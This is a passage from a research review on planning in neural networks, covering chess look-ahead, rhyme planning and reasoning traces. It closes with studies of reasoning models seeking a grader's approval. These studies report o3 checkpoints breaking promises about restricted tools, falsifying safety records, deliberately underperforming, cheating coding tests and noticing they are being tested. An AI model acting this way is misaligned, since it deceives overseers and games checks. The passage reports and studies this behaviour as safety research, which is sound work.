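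The value head's estimates contradict this choice. They give White a 99.5% chance of winning after the rook capture and a 0.9% chance after the king move. A player that tried every move and compared the value head's estimates would find the right move.

### What overrides the solution

Since the network tends to replace sacrifices with quiet moves, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play. To measure safety, they used an old version of Stockfish, which has separate hand-written formulas for features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much the moves it favoured would change each formula's score. Earlier layers favour moves that threaten the opponent, while later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

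They then steered the network against its preference for reducing the opponent's threats. Using positions from ordinary computer chess games, they found a direction in the activations that produces this preference, and subtracted it after layer 13, at a strength chosen on a separate set of puzzles. After this, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles that its final output had previously got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, its success rate rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%, with 519 puzzles newly solved and 129 newly failed. Random directions helped much less.

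Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so part of this gain might come from any push towards aggression. With steering, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than recover answers the network had already found. Sandmann and colleagues tested whether steering worked only by favouring captures, checks and sacrifices. This explained some of the effect, but three of their four safety-related directions worked better than that explanation would predict. A preference for safety is therefore probably one cause of the errors, although nobody has traced how the network implements it.

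The training target does not explain the network's mistakes. When the researchers ran Leela's self-play search on the 8,648 puzzles, it gave the right move 93.1% of its visits on average, so a network that matched its target perfectly would have solved almost all of them. But positions like these are rare, so mistakes on them add little to the average loss that training reduces. Similarly, training did not remove the maze agents' habit of seeking the corner, because the habit failed too rarely to reduce their reward much.

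The same late layers also make the network much stronger. In 63% of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final block of computation displaced it. The last layer as a whole nevertheless adds about 600 rating points. This figure probably overstates the layer's value, since the policy head was not trained to read the output of layer 13 directly, but removing the layer would not be a sensible fix.

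### Finding a line without judging it won

In 97.0% of the overridden puzzles, the value head rates the position after the right move above the position after the move the network chose. But this comparison requires two further passes through the network, each on the board after one of the moves, so it does not show that the network rated the right move higher when it chose the other one.

In the puzzle position, the value head rates a loss as more likely than a win. Its average estimates are 21.6% for a win, 42.1% for a draw and 36.3% for a loss. The estimate for a win rises to 75.6% only after the right move. In the rook puzzle, the value head gives White a 20% chance of winning before the capture that wins the queen.

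These low estimates are consistent with the policy head's move probabilities. Averaging the value head's estimates after every legal move, weighted by the probability the policy gives each move, yields a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. The right move has a probability of 16.9% and contributes more than half of the 23.0%. So both heads give the winning line some weight, but too little.

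The network has therefore computed the moves of a winning line and some support for starting it, but not a firm evaluation that the line wins. Similarly, the volunteers who learned part of the two-step game's structure did not use it to choose.

Internal evidence of planning is harder to use because the look-ahead does not always decide the move. Assuming that it does would lead to the wrong prediction in thousands of puzzles. The moves alone are also misleading, because the network can find solutions that it does not play. A modest intervention makes it play many of them, and so does adding the search back. The search needs more steps than it would with the ranking from layer 13, because the final layer gives the right move a lower starting probability. On puzzles the network already solves, the final layer helps the search.

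### A missed mate in one

Lin and colleagues examined a position in which White can checkmate immediately by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave the highest probability, 35.8%, to a pawn capture on g7. It gave the checkmate 28.8% and a different queen capture 26.1%.

The network represented the facts that make the move checkmate. Some features encoded that White's bishop on d3 covers h7, so the king cannot take the queen. Another marked the squares that Black's rook defends, and h7 was not among them. When the researchers copied this feature's activation onto h7, as if the rook did defend it, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%.

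The obstacle was a feature that detects White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate. Removing the feature raised the probability of the mating move to 90.6%, and taking the pawn off the board had nearly the same effect. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and without the feature the network behaved as though the queen were unprotected and ought to move. But this loss of protection explains only a small part of the change, since imitating it directly raised the mating move's probability by less than four percentage points. Removing the feature also shifted a sign of danger from g2 to g7, which may have made the network less likely to play the pawn capture.

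Lin and colleagues conclude that the network overrated defensive considerations. Their result, from a different network and method, agrees with the evidence for a safety preference, but it comes from a detailed study of one position. A tree search would avoid this error here because it scores checkmate exactly as soon as it tries the move.

### Could heuristics explain the look-ahead?

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still doubt that the network looks ahead. Strong players know many standard sacrifices by sight, and the network might likewise recognise the knight sacrifice on g6 as part of a familiar pattern that includes a rook arriving on h4. Patching h4 would then disrupt the pattern, and a probe could read the rook move from the pattern, even if the network never worked out the consequences of any move. Choosing puzzles that a small network fails does little to rule this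 out, because it excludes only the patterns a small network can learn. Cruz says that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

The rankings from earlier layers need similar caution. Those layers play weakly and favour captures and checks. In 98.3% of the overridden puzzles, the right move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so an early layer could often rank it first merely because of that preference. In the rook puzzle, the right move already ranked first after layer 0, which is too early for much look-ahead.

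Sandmann and colleagues tried to estimate how often look-ahead was necessary. They used 2,068 overridden puzzles in which patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the layer-12 connection displaced the right move in 29.9% of these puzzles, while cutting the head's most active other connection did so in 5.8%. Cutting a similar connection in layer 13 as well as the layer-12 one raised the figure to 44.4%. The true share of puzzles that needed look-ahead could be higher, because information may take other routes. But in many of these puzzles, simpler preferences may have been enough to rank the right move first.

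Maia-3, a related network that imitates human players at a rating the user sets, gives the sceptic some further support. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, found that raising the rating from 700 to 2500 shifts the most influential attention heads towards deeper layers. If the deeper layers were used to calculate further ahead, the shift should be greater for longer mates. The shift exceeded that for other moves in the same positions by 0.15 layers for mates in one, 0.10 for mates in two and 0.12 for mates in three, with overlapping margins of error. For knight moves that attack the king and queen together, the excess was 0.51 layers. Higher skill therefore seems to recruit deeper layers more for particular patterns than for longer lines. This is only indirect evidence about Leela, because Maia-3 learned from human moves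 and the shift does not measure how far ahead a network looks.

The best reply to the sceptic is the experiment that blocked the effects of a piece on its future square. A stored pattern could include that square, but it is less clear why recognising the pattern should depend on heads that trace where that piece could go next. The layer-12 head also handles similar patterns at the third and fifth moves, which suggests a reusable mechanism. The network probably does look ahead, in that it represents future moves and uses them to choose the present one, but with a mechanism that works best on familiar kinds of tactic. Cruz suggests testing such networks on chess with slightly different rules, which would resemble the test on oversized boards that the Sokoban agent passed with small adjustments.

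### The four questions

Leela's network scores every legal move and develops continuations for at least some of them, so it compares options in a limited sense. A tree search also shifts effort from one line to another when it finds a strong reply in the first. There is no clear evidence that Leela's network does this within a single pass.

When the network plays without search, the policy head's scores determine the move. The value head is often more accurate, but it does not affect that choice, much like the coin agent's critic. Its estimates affect the move only when a search uses them.

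The network's weights are fixed, but it is hard to say what objective it scores moves against. The full engine's objective is to win, and its search counts checkmate as a win whatever the network predicts. The network itself learned to predict how a search would distribute its visits among moves. Its scores combine calculated lines with general preferences such as safety, and the balance between them changes from layer to layer.

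These studies do not measure how many rating points the internal look-ahead adds. It matters a great deal in the puzzles, but researchers selected those puzzles because they seemed to require look-ahead, and it may contribute much less in ordinary positions. In the 8,648 overridden puzzles, look-ahead could raise the probability of the right move but did not change the move the network played.

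## Language models: planning ahead in a sentence and in written reasoning

Leela's network picks a move in a single pass over the board. A language model makes one pass for every token it writes, which gives it two ways to plan. It may select a later word in its activations and choose the words before it to fit, in which case the plan isn't visible in the text until that word appears. Or it may write out possible futures and use that text to choose between them. Developers train *reasoning models* to plan in the second way, by writing out long reasoning before the answer.

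A single forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation. But attention lets later passes read the activations of earlier ones, so a hidden plan can outlast the pass that formed it. Written reasoning can continue for thousands of tokens.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Rhyme is a convenient test of hidden planning because a rhyming word has to match a sound from the line before. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing something sensible and looking for a rhyme only near the end of the line.

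Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features come from a *transcoder*, an auxiliary network that reproduces part of a model's computation using a large set of readable features, much as a sparse autoencoder does for activations. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison.

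Editing the features changed the whole line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and did not rhyme. They then added the "rabbit" or "green" feature in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. They also tried the edit at different places in the carrot poem, and it changed the final word only when made at the line break.

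This is good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans some of its rhymes, but not that it plans all of them. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the model may have improvised, or the transcoder may have missed the features. Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

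### Planning one word ahead

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, test for hidden planning in much the same way as Nainani and colleagues. They define *forward planning* as a representation of a later word causing the model to produce that word, and *backward planning* as the representation also causing the model to write a lead-up that suits the word. Suppose a model has read "The capital of Texas" and already represents "Austin". If this representation only causes the model to write "Austin" after "is", the model has not planned backward, because it would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

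Researchers tested five sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models released in 2025, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to continue prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "accountant", which needs "an" before it, so the model has to anticipate the noun when choosing the article. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

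In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article, and they fed into other features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made the model less likely to write "an". Multiplying such features by five made "an" much more likely in cases that a model had got wrong. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so those models seem to have the beginnings of the mechanism. They sometimes made mistakes even when they had worked out the later word. In a similar task, for example, models could calculate how many dogs were left and still write "there are 1 dog".

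Hanna and Ameisen found similar features for "there is 1 dog left". A sceptic could say that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning, but they argue that this explanation is much less plausible for the phrase about the dog.

### Planning a line of verse

Planning a whole line is harder, and Hanna and Ameisen found little evidence of it in Qwen3. The largest model completed couplets with a true rhyme about 60% of the time, but it mostly improvised, as Anthropic's researchers had expected Claude to do. Near the end of the second line, features that detect an approaching line ending direct attention back to the end of the first line, which retrieves the sound to match.

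When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for a couplet's rhyme sound with those from another couplet, the larger models produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. The words before the rhyme changed too, but with the edit still in place, a model was about as likely to produce the new rhyme after the original words as after the changed ones.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, studied 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and reached a more positive conclusion. They calculated the average difference in activations between first lines ending in two different sounds, then added 1.5 times this difference at one token near the end of a new first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model from Google, followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a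 golden light".

The researchers tested whether the lead-up prepared for the rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to supply the missing word. Every model produced the intended sound more often than chance. Models produced the new sound after steered lines about as often as they produced the original sound after ordinary lines. Planning was weaker in smaller models and stronger in models further trained to follow instructions.

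These two results conflict less than they seem to. Hanna and Ameisen kept the steering on while the model chose its last word. This gave the model a strong cue to the rhyme regardless of the preceding words, and may have hidden a small benefit from them. Maar and colleagues removed the other cues, but their steering could pass on a subject as well as a sound, because first lines that end in "-ight" may tend to share subjects, such as stars and evening. A line about evening is likely to end in "night" or "light" even if the model planned nothing.

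Both studies also found that much of the preparation happens close to the rhyme. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that carry the rhyme into the second line and affect word choice mainly near the end of that line. In the largest Qwen3 model, Hanna and Ameisen found occasional features that set up short phrases such as "in the night". Open models of this size therefore seem to prepare the last few words of a line more than the line as a whole.

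### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Changing the activations on the last word of the first line may change what the model has to rhyme with, rather than a plan, because a model can improvise by looking back at that word when it needs a rhyme. This is similar to changing the maze agent's internal representation of where the cheese is. An effect from changing activations at the line break is better evidence of planning, because it suggests that the model has prepared something there for later use.

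Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared activations at the last word of a couplet's first line with those at the line break after it. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, most accurately in the larger models. But patching in activations there from a couplet with a different rhyme produced that rhyme in at most 7% of completions by every model except Gemma-3-27B, where it did so in 67%. Patching at the last word of the first line produced the other rhyme in 75% to 85% of completions by the largest model in each family.

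About halfway through Gemma-3-27B's layers, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break. Ma and Rui traced nearly all of this shift to five attention heads. Their patching used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the difference from the other models is very large.

Size alone does not explain the difference between models, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as big as Gemma-3-27B yet kept relying on the last word. Gemma-3-27B may also store only a sound at the line break, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku represented particular words in advance.

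Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason why planning might be slow to develop. In ordinary training, a model predicts each word of text that a person has already written. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", it still continues from "an". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own writing has to continue from its own mistakes, so this kind of training may encourage planning more.

### Is the rhyme an objective?

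While Claude writes its line, the word "rabbit" works much like a goal. The model writes a line that leads to "rabbit", or to "green" if an experimenter adds that word instead. The target is therefore a separate part of the mechanism, which an experimenter can change while the rest keeps working. Nobody has found such a part in the maze agent, and the nearest equivalent in the Sokoban agent is the location of a target square.

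But the prompt sets this target, and the target has no use after the line ends. The target is also the result of a selection, and the conditions for that selection are closer to an objective. "Rabbit" became a candidate because it rhymes with "grab it" and goes with carrots. The model does not seem to enforce these two conditions after choosing a target, since it completed lines that ended in "green" and failed to rhyme.

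"Rabbit" is therefore better described as a temporary subgoal, like a square through which the Sokoban agent plans to push a box. A language model could have many such subgoals without a lasting aim that selects them, but it could also have a lasting aim that short poems would not reveal.

### Search trees in written reasoning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied written planning in a game called four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on any empty square of a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a line wins. The game is probably much rarer than chess in training data, so models have less chance to rely on remembered moves.

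Twenty-seven models played 1,404 games. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so the analysis covered the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. All 14 date from 2025 or earlier.

Another model, GPT-5, converted each piece of reasoning into a search tree containing the first moves considered, the opponent's replies, the answers to those replies and so on. The researchers checked its work by converting 140 pieces by hand, and its trees closely matched theirs. The handmade trees contained 800 first moves, 186 replies and 164 later moves, so they were broad and shallow.

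Models that wrote larger trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B also won more often at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. The weights were the same, so the extra reasoning helped. Breadth seems to matter more than depth. Models that considered more first moves won more games, but among models with equal breadth, looking further ahead made no measurable difference.

### Whole trees and immediate successors

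Chen and colleagues then tested which rule best predicts a model's move from its tree. All the rules score a position by counting patterns such as open rows of two or three pieces. The *full-tree* rule works backward from the ends of the written lines, as a conventional chess program does. The *myopic* rule scores only the position immediately after each first move. A third rule mixes the two. For a position in which the opponent is about to reply, it gives

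V = (1 − γ) h + γ min V′

where h is the position's own score and min V′ is the lowest value among the positions after the replies in the tree. Setting γ to 0 gives the myopic rule, and setting it to 1 gives the full-tree rule.

Suppose move A leads to a position that scores 6, but the opponent's best reply reduces the score to −3. Move B leads to a position that scores 4, and the best reply reduces it to 2. The myopic rule picks A and the full-tree rule picks B. The mixed rule values A at 6 − 9γ and B at 4 − 2γ, so it switches from A to B when γ exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

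The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 models with enough data. When the two rules disagreed and one was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the full-tree rule 512 times. The best-fitting γ was close to 0 for every model. The models wrote out deeper lines, but mostly chose as if they had evaluated only the positions immediately after their own moves.

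People playing the same game show the opposite pattern. In an earlier study, a tree-search model predicted their moves better than a myopic one. People searched an estimated four to six moves deep, counting both players' moves, and more expert players searched deeper. The language models' deepest lines averaged 1.8 moves. However, researchers inferred the human depths from people's choices and read the models' depths from their text, so the figures are not directly comparable.

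The test may also be slightly biased against the full-tree rule. If the reasoning includes a reply to one move but not to another, the rule scores the first move after the opponent's reply and the second before any reply, so a move can score lower just because the model examined it further. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set of patterns, the myopic rule still fitted every model better, but γ rose to between 0.21 and 0.44 for three of them. At 0.44, a model would choose B in the example, so deeper lines may have some influence on the choices of a few models.

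A model that chooses a move without looking ahead can still take the future into account. If its score for a position counts the opponent's open row of three, the score already allows for the move that would complete the row, so the model doesn't have to simulate that move. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more games, so some of their foresight seems to be built into how they judge a position.

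### Does the written search cause the move?

A model might choose a move before it writes its reasoning, so that the reasoning has no effect on the choice. To test this, Chen and colleagues deleted parts of three models' reasoning and made each model choose again without reasoning further. The table shows how often each model's move changed.

| What the researchers deleted | From the chosen move's branch | From the largest other branch |
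|---|---|---|
| The final decision and the whole branch | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs that mention only first moves | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% | 2.1%, 0.0%, 1.7% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs on deeper moves | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% | 1.7%, 0.0%, 1.7% |

Deleting only the final decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. The written analysis therefore helps cause the model's choice of move, though the model made the same move without it in 40% to 68% of turns. Nearly all of the effect comes from the shallow paragraphs, and restoring deeper ones adds very little.

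The deeper lines could still have mattered earlier, while the model was writing. The researchers would have kept a paragraph that mentions only one move and concludes that it looks strong, along with the rest of the shallow analysis, but the model may have reached that conclusion by working through the deeper lines they deleted. The experiment shows that the models rarely need to reread those lines when making the final choice. The stronger claim, that the lines never had much influence, depends mainly on the comparison of rules.

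Chen and colleagues suggest that attention may be poor at carrying values back through a long text. Alternatively, the models may predict distant positions so unreliably that ignoring them is sensible. Newer models could differ in both respects, particularly if training rewards them for using results from deeper in the tree.

A model's written reasoning may also describe steps it didn't carry out. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked on a problem that needed the square root of 0.64, Anthropic's researchers found features for the intermediate step it described. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes claimed to have done a calculation that they could find no trace of. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead to that answer. This resembles planning a line toward a rhyme, with the hinted answer as the target.

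### Better moves without clearer strategy

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's moves without making its grasp of strategy easier to detect. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small models from 2024, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to reason about a tic-tac-toe board and then choose a move. They used GRPO, a policy-gradient method whose baseline is the average reward for several answers to the same prompt. They rewarded legal moves, the correct answer format and, in some runs, the best move. The trained models found the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the model and set-up. Untrained models that had to use the same answer format did so in at most 8%.

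Even before training, probes could read whose turn it was and how far the game had progressed. They were less able to read whether the player had to block or could force a win, and training did not help. The models chose the corresponding move on a rotated or reflected board only a little over half the time, although ties between equally good moves may explain some of the mismatches. The best model's accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn in characters instead of described in words.

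A probe of the models' activations also perfectly distinguished legal boards from boards that could never arise in a real game, but the models went on making ordinary moves on the impossible boards. As with the deep lines in four-in-a-row, the available information did not change the choice of move.

Nagar and Tan conclude that training taught the models to make better use of what the prompt already contained. But they read the activations only at the end of the prompt, before the models had written any reasoning, so their probes would have missed any threats and blocks the models worked out in their written text.

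### The four questions

Language models can compare options in writing, and the reasoning models in four-in-a-row usually considered several first moves before choosing one. There is weaker evidence that models compare options without writing them down. Claude 3.5 Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active as alternatives before it wrote its line, but nobody has shown that it predicted how the line would turn out with each word.

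The activation of a candidate word affects whether the model writes it, so activations give a crude ranking of the candidates. In the game four-in-a-row, researchers fitted a simple scoring formula to the models' choices, and it predicts many of them. They have not found a part inside the models that matches the formula.

The standard for a good response depends on the prompt. Rhyme matters for a line or two when the prompt asks for a couplet, and winning matters when it sets up a game. The same weights produce both responses, but none of these experiments tested whether a single objective underlies both.

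The benefit of comparing moves is clearest in GPT-OSS-120B, which won more games when it reasoned for longer. Such gains seem to come more from considering more first moves than from looking further ahead. A model can write rhyming verse without much planning. The largest Qwen3 model rhymed about 60% of the time, mostly by finding the rhyming sound at the point where it was needed.

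## Reasoning models: do they pursue the grader's approval?

A language model pursues a rhyme or a win at four-in-a-row only while the prompt asks for it. If a reasoning model has an objective that persists across prompts, a natural candidate is a high grade, because a grader scores its answers on every task in its reinforcement learning. A *grader* is the automated process that assigns the score, for example by running tests on the model's code. Unlike the maze and coin agents, reasoning models are trained on text about graders and rewards before their reinforcement learning begins.

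### Two motives, one behaviour

Suppose a user asks for a sorting program and the grader tests whether it sorts. A model whose goal is a working program and a model whose goal is a high grade will both write a program that works. Their behaviour differs only when the grader rewards something other than what the user or developer wants. Adding such cases to training may not help, since a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards still earns full reward, whatever its goal.

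*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This degree can vary by task. For example, a model might reason about hidden tests while writing code but never reason about grading in casual conversation.

Some models write openly about their graders. Højmark and colleagues tested two *checkpoints* (copies saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on tasks designed to bring out reward-seeking. The checkpoints discussed the grader in 30% to 32% of their reasoning transcripts and aimed their final action at satisfying it in 39% to 42%. In one transcript, a user asked for a random odd number, but metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader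 and gave an even number.

Such transcripts are hard to turn into a measurement. A model can act on a belief about the grader without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't clearly match its final action. Putting the grader's preference in the prompt and checking whether the model follows it doesn't work well either. In some transcripts the model took the stated preference for a trap and did what the user wanted, because it expected the real grader to reward that. So a reward-seeker and a model that cares about the user can again give the same answer.

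### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, avoid the prompt by training the false belief into the model. They began with choices of programming style that have no right answer. In the language Python, for instance, a programmer can build a list with a loop or with a one-line expression called a comprehension. The method has four steps:

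1. Describe a fictional world in which OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, while users prefer loops.
2. Have a language model expand each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
3. Train one copy of the model on these documents. Train another copy on documents from the reverse world, where the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions.
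4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each one uses comprehensions.

The measure is the difference between the copies:

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the grader prefers loops)

If the rates are 70% and 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users would have a negative gap, and one that ignores both parties would have a gap near zero. Percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%, so the researchers use log-odds for some results, as in the chess experiments. A rise from 40% to 70% is 1.25 in log-odds, while a rise from 90% to 98% is 1.69.

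The documents describe what each party wants but never show an AI model acting on it. If they did, the trained copy might simply imitate the models they show.

The researchers added the second party because teaching the model only one party's preference caused a problem in early trials. A model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and switched to comprehensions. A model could likewise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. When the documents give users the opposite preference, a shift towards the grader can't be an attempt to please users.

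### Checking the measure

To test the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, one of the models that played four-in-a-row. One version tried to please the grader, another tried to please users, and the third tried to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified the party each version was trying to please every time. The version that tried to please the grader sided with it over users by 81 points.

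The version that pleased users gave weaker results, showing little or no preference for users over the grader on three other sets of coding tasks. The researchers attribute this to how that version was trained, because the original GPT-OSS-120B already leaned towards the grader. That may be right, but the method has still had less success at recognising a model that serves users than one that serves graders.

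A more independent check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. The mean gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B and 86 for the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had judged to have learned to cheat less thoroughly, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents did not mention the tricks that either model had learned, so GPT-OSS-120B, at least, had picked up something broader than a few ways to fool a test.

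### What happened to o3 during training

The o3 checkpoints came from a long run of reinforcement learning aimed at capability, before any safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the researchers set the other parties against one another, for instance users against the law, the gaps between them changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had merely become more responsive to whatever they read in the documents, all the gaps should have grown. The size of the trend varied considerably between sets of tasks.

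A second experiment tested honesty instead of programming style. In a test called Broken Promises Coding, the model promises a supervisor that it will not use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

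| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 in the late one. The late checkpoint often stated the choice explicitly in its reasoning. A second honesty test, in which the model faces penalties unless it falsifies safety records, showed the same pattern.

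The late checkpoint already broke promises at a rate close to 87% before it was given any documents, so the documents did not cause this behaviour. Those about a grader that rewards honesty reduced the rate. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest in general. Comparing the two copies cancels most of that effect, since both were given text about honesty.

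### How far to trust the trend

The gap depends on how firmly the model holds the new belief and how much it cares what the grader wants. A late checkpoint might show a larger gap because it recalls documents about graders more readily after months of training under them, rather than because it cares more. On some tasks the models seldom recalled the implanted facts at all. The researchers matched the documents about the two parties for length, tone and variety, but they acknowledge that some other difference could still favour one party.

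The fictional preferences also vary in plausibility. A grader that scores code by its style is easier to believe in than a company leadership with a strict policy on quotation marks, which a model may give little weight because it is so strange. This could widen the gap at every checkpoint, but it explains the gap's growth over training less well, unless later checkpoints are also better at recognising implausible preferences.

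The result may not hold for other models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 as a course project and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. Its training may have been too short or too different from o3's to produce the effect, but so far the evidence of growth over training comes from a single run.

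### Reasoning about oversight

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied the same o3 run more broadly in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog. They counted how often the model reasoned about feedback or monitoring outside the story of its task. They call this *metagaming*, after players of tabletop games who use knowledge their characters could not have.

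Metagaming increased during the run, both on tests of alignment and on difficult engineering tasks. In one narrower kind, the model remarks that it is in an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on alignment tests, although the run contained no alignment training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because on the task about falsifying records, metagaming grew steadily while reasoning length hardly changed. The model also began to search its files for a grader and to use odd words, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whoever might be checking.

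Safety training changed this reasoning unevenly. The table compares the end of the capability run with the released model.

| Test | Metagaming | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |
| Deliberate underperformance | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

The drop on the first test could mean that the model learned to be honest for its own sake, or that it still thinks about who is checking but has stopped writing it down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which. Such reasoning is rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in roughly 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool and in 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

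A model can think about its grader without seeking the grader's approval, so metagaming is not the same as reward-seeking. Olmo may be an example. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* describes two versions that differ only by about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version remarked about twice as often that it was being tested, but vigji found no matching increase in Olmo's preference for the grader.

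Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5 internally represents the grader in some coding tasks, even when its reasoning doesn't mention one. Steering the model against this representation changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the representation was contributing to the score. However, most of the changes were in style and presentation, and the steering did not reveal any serious misbehaviour that the representation had been suppressing.

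### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A network could in principle earn full reward on every task without a thought about graders, by learning a separate habit for each one. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to ask when reasoning about reward would win out instead. It splits a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about reward and those that don't. If p is the share that do, the average reward is

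average reward = p × R + (1 − p) × L

where R is the average reward of attempts that reason about the grader and L that of attempts relying on local habits. Training changes all three quantities. It raises p while R exceeds L, and it improves whichever approach the model practises more. Since p starts out tiny, local habits get nearly all the practice on a single task. They may catch up before reward-seeking has had time to spread.

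Training on more tasks can make reward-seeking common if it carries over between tasks and local habits do not. As a simplified example, suppose reward-seeking starts at 1% of attempts, which is −4.6 in log-odds. On each task, its advantage over the local habit is 0.10 in the first round of training, 0.09 in the second and so on, reaching zero after ten rounds. If each round adds the current advantage to the log-odds of reward-seeking, one task adds 0.55 in total, which raises reward-seeking from 1% to only 1.7%. Training on ten tasks at once, with full carry-over, adds 5.5 and raises it to 71%.

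If reward-seeking starts with a 0.1% share instead of 1%, it needs 13 tasks rather than 9 to pass one half. In the full model, rare kinds of reasoning also get smaller updates because they seldom occur, so the number of tasks needed grows faster as the starting share falls. The number of tasks plotted against the starting share is roughly a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

This argument assumes that thinking about the grader gives an advantage, that it has no drawbacks, and that practice at the task itself doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts. Readers of *Physics of RL* questioned the assumption that there are no drawbacks. They also pointed out that many useful skills, such as arithmetic, carry over between tasks but have nothing to do with reward. The wish to do what the user asks is a bigger problem for the argument, because it also earns reward on nearly every task, as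 long as the grader is accurate. Training on varied tasks favours general strategies over task-specific habits, but it doesn't by itself favour seeking reward over being helpful.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues developed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they tested it on several training set-ups. Arguments about these pressures have been mostly qualitative. The researchers want to test those arguments with measurements and find out which pressures make misaligned traits more common.

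### When reward cannot decide

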